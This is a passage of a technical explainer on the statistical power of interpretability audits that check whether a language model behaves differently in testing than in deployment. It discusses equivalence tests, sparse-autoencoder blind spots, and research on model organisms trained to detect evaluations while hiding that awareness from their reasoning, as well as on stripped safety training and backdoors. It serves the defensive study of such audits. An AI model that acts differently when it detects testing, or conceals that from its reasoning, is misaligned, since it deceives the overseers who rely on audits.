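Every correction that removes false findings also removes some real ones. Bonferroni missed 63 of the 100 real differences in the dictionary example. In a safety audit, a miss may be the more serious error, because it could let a developer release a model that behaves worse in deployment than it did in testing. A false finding leads to some follow-up work, provided that someone checks it before publication.

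An empty list is hard to interpret because an audit can miss real differences. Suppose 100 of the 32,768 features differ between testing and deployment by 0.2 standard deviations each, and the auditor has 200 prompts per context. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate finds nothing in nearly 60% of such audits.

### How many prompts does a small difference need?

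For a difference of *d* standard deviations, the number of prompts needed in each context is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

where α is the p-value cut-off and $z_q$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *q* of the area below it. For 80% power, the second term is 0.84. With a cut-off of 0.05, the first is 1.96, so a difference of 0.2 needs about 390 prompts per context. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

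| Cut-off | Prompts per context for a difference of 0.2 | Prompts per context for a feature that fires on 1% of test and 2% of deployment prompts | Smallest difference that 200 prompts per context detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no correction | 390 | 2,300 | 0.28 |
| 0.00027, BH | 1,000 | 5,900 | 0.45 |
| 0.0000015, Bonferroni | 1,600 | 9,400 | 0.56 |

The BH row assumes that about 89 features pass together. If the model distinguished the contexts through a single feature, that feature would need a p-value of about 0.000003, and the auditor would need about 1,500 prompts per context. BH is therefore hardly more sensitive than Bonferroni when only one feature differs between contexts.

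Matched prompts reduce these numbers. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions, as in the earlier example, about 200 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 at the BH cut-off.

Pairing does not help if the sample doesn't include the relevant situation. If a model behaves differently only on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 deployment prompts, a random sample of 200 prompts will contain no such request 98% of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

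### Equivalence tests

A p-value above the cut-off means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The feature in the first example fired on 12 of 200 test prompts and 5 of 200 deployment prompts, which gives a p-value of 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in firing rates runs from −0.4 to 7.4 percentage points.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) notes that a non-significant result on its control tasks does not establish equivalence to zero. The paper scores whether a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when told to reason step by step or when told to answer directly. The score should be near zero for simple arithmetic, which needs no chain of reasoning. One model scored 0.58 on arithmetic, about 40% of its score on multi-step problems,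 with a p-value of 0.046. A Holm correction across 16 tests raised the p-value to 0.46, which made the control look cleaner without changing the score.

To support a claim that two contexts are alike, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first states a tolerance Δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other. The auditor rejects it at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ:

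$$-\Delta < \hat d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations and the measured difference is 0.05. With 200 prompts per context, the confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, which extends beyond the tolerance, so the auditor cannot claim equivalence. With 1,000, it runs from −0.02 to 0.12, and the auditor can. A small sample therefore makes it harder to report that nothing differs. With 135 prompts or fewer per context, the interval is too wide to fit inside the tolerance, whatever the measured difference. If the true difference is zero, about 430 prompts per context give an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

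Claiming that every feature in the dictionary is within the tolerance is more demanding, because every interval must fit inside it. The auditor needs no further correction for this claim, because if any feature truly exceeds the tolerance, that feature's own test already limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. But if even one of the 32,768 intervals extends past the tolerance by chance, the auditor can't make the claim. Even if no feature differed and the tests were independent, the auditor would need about 1,900 prompts per context for an 80% chance of success. An auditor who instead wants to list which features are equivalent does have to correct for the number tested.

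For rare features, a tolerance is easier to judge when it is stated as a difference in firing rates rather than in standard deviations. A feature could fire on nearly 2% of test prompts and never in deployment, yet still be within a seemingly strict tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations.

### An auditing test with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance to compare the outputs of two models. The auditor might be a regulator who can only send prompts to a certified model and wants to know whether it has changed. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1 on a property such as toxicity.

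The test is a bet of the kind used for e-values. A small neural network φ, which the auditor trains only on earlier prompts, transforms the scores so as to bring out any difference between the models. The auditor starts with one dollar and multiplies it after each prompt by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where *b* and *b′* are the old and new models' scores and ε is the tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average gap that any permitted network could find. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the bet makes no profit on average. As with other e-processes, reporting a shift only on reaching 20 dollars limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

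The researchers removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning, then tested the resulting versions with the tolerance set to zero. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when the test compared each original model with itself.

The researchers then set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as classifying text or writing code. As the researchers raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance, the test detected that version less often. For one version, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs even though the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the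 time, so this may be chance.

In a translation example, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Both tolerances come from changes the auditor already considers harmless.

If Richter and colleagues' test raises no alarm, that does not show that the shift is within the tolerance, because this is the test's null hypothesis. The minimum-effect null for features has the same form. An equivalence test reverses it and takes as its null that the shift exceeds the tolerance.

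| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The difference is zero | There is some difference |
| Minimum-effect or behavioural-shift test | The difference is within the tolerance | The difference exceeds the tolerance |
| Equivalence test | The difference is at or beyond the tolerance | The difference is within the tolerance |

The researchers also say they did not design the test for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear on general prompts. An auditor could adapt it to compare contexts by giving one model the testing and deployment versions of each request, but this limitation would remain.

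### Differences that more prompts cannot reveal

Using more prompts makes it easier to detect differences only in the features the auditor tests. Selecting 512 features by average activation, as in the knockoff study, leaves out 98% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar argues that this favours features that are both active and discriminative, but an average that ignores the labels cannot measure how well a feature discriminates. A feature with a value of 10 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below one with a value of 0.2 on every prompt.

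The SAE may also have no feature for the concept that matters. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 true directions. When all the directions were equally common, one type of SAE, BatchTopK, recovered three of them while explaining about 67% of the variance, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied and the rarest directions appeared in about one sample in 300,000, all four types of SAE missed the rare ones. A scan could therefore find nothing because the dictionary lacks the relevant direction. To check for this, the auditor can train a probe on the raw activations for matched prompts, or on the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and calibrate it by shuffling the labels and retraining. If the probe separates the contexts and no feature does, the scan has missed a difference.

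Even a feature with an accurate label may not fire on all the text that the label describes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they measured had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

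Badly written passages do not fully explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. These averages may be too high because the researchers excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the sampled features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

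If a feature misses occurrences equally often in both contexts, more prompts can compensate. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the feature that should fire on 1% and 2% of prompts fires on 0.5% and 1%, and the auditor needs about 12,000 prompts per context at the BH cut-off instead of 5,900. If sensitivity differs between contexts, more prompts may not help. Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of test prompts and 10% of deployment prompts, and the feature fires on half of the first group and all of the second. It then fires on 10% of prompts in each context, and no number of prompts will reveal the difference. This could happen through absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, fails to fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does.

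Huang and colleagues found that rare features in TopK SAEs often stop firing when text is paraphrased. To find the cause, they varied the dictionary size and the number of features allowed to fire at once. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. Allowing more active features also improved reconstruction, so an auditor who picks the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error may get less reliable rare features.

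This appears to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result that sensitivity falls with dictionary size and rises with the number of active features. But Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features that passed their filters, mostly in another type of SAE, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at rare features in TopK SAEs and averaged activations over each text. An auditor should measure sensitivity in the SAE the audit uses, for example by paraphrasing a sample of the audit's prompts.

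A change to the training objective helped somewhat. It penalises the SAE when a feature that fired on the original text ranks below its competitors, or too close to them, on the paraphrase. On 856 new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, so they still disappeared in about 45% of paraphrases. The change gave a small improvement in a Qwen model and none in Gemma 2 9B.

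### Planting a known difference

An auditor can measure the detection rate by planting differences and checking how many the audit finds. The simplest version starts from a same-context control, which compares two random halves of the data from one context. The auditor raises the values of 50 features in one half by 0.2 standard deviations and runs the audit. The detection rate for differences of that size is the share of those 50 features that the audit reports, averaged over many splits.

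Changing the feature values tests only the statistics. To test the SAE as well, the auditor can add a direction to the model's activations before the SAE processes them. The direction should come from outside the SAE's dictionary, for instance from a pair of contrasting prompts, because the SAE would easily represent a direction from its own dictionary.

The most complete test uses a model organism, which is a common name for a model trained to behave differently in testing and deployment. The model that adds type hints to its code during evaluation is one example. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, while keeping both the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The sign gives each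 answer a label for whether the model recognised an evaluation, which is more informative than whether the prompt came from a benchmark.

Without special instructions, the model marked 91% of answers on the knowledge test MMLU, 8% on WildChat conversations and none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt called the interaction an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94%. The model therefore reacts mostly to the wording of test questions unless the system prompt mentions an evaluation, so it is a poor substitute for a model that detects subtle safety tests.

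The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the activations that preceded it, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and activation oracles. They built all of these from the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. None predicted it reliably, although the model relied on conspicuous cues. Applying the probes and readouts at 11 points in the text gives 352 combinations. About 18 of these would be significant at 0.05 by chance alone, so looking only at the best one would have been misleading.

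Donnelly and colleagues' model would suit such a test, though they did not scan its SAE features. The model marked 61% of answers on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. An auditor could compare the marked and unmarked answers within BBH. This would remove much of the difference in format between benchmarks and chat, though BBH contains several kinds of problem.

A detection rate from one planted behaviour may not apply to another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small models using seven training techniques. How easily interpretability methods found a behaviour depended strongly on the behaviour itself, the training objective and the model, even after adjusting for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model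 organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that measures of a model organism's quality, such as its general capabilities, also predict how well these methods recover its behaviour. An auditor should therefore plant several behaviours in different ways and treat an easy success with caution. Planting only a few differences also gives an imprecise estimate, since finding 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

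The detection rate determines how reassuring an empty list is. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has a difference of the planted kind, and the audit gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no such difference. If the audit detects such differences 80% of the time, an empty list lowers the chance to about 5%. If it detects them 15% of the time, the chance falls only to about 19%.

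### Lenient screens and strict claims

When missing a real difference would be serious, the auditor can screen with a more lenient threshold. In the dictionary example, BH at 50% would find about 93 real differences and 93 false ones, compared with 80 and 9 at 10%. The 13 extra real differences make this worthwhile if missing one is worse than following up about six or seven false leads. With the ablations and matched controls described earlier, following up the longer list would take about 149,000 model runs instead of 71,000.

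A lenient screen makes sense when the follow-up, such as ablation, takes too much compute to run on every feature. It is less useful when the follow-up only repeats the context comparison on an equal number of new prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for the 186 selected features, that follow-up would confirm about 75 of the real differences, whereas combining both sets of prompts and applying Bonferroni to the whole dictionary would find about 94.

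A public claim that a named feature differs between testing and deployment needs the strict threshold, because readers will treat it as a finding about the model and may not see the other flagged features. But a strict correction, like using fewer prompts, makes it easier for an audit to flag nothing. A developer who wants to claim publicly that a model works the same way in both contexts should therefore have to pass an equivalence test with a tolerance fixed in advance and publish the audit's detection rate for planted differences.
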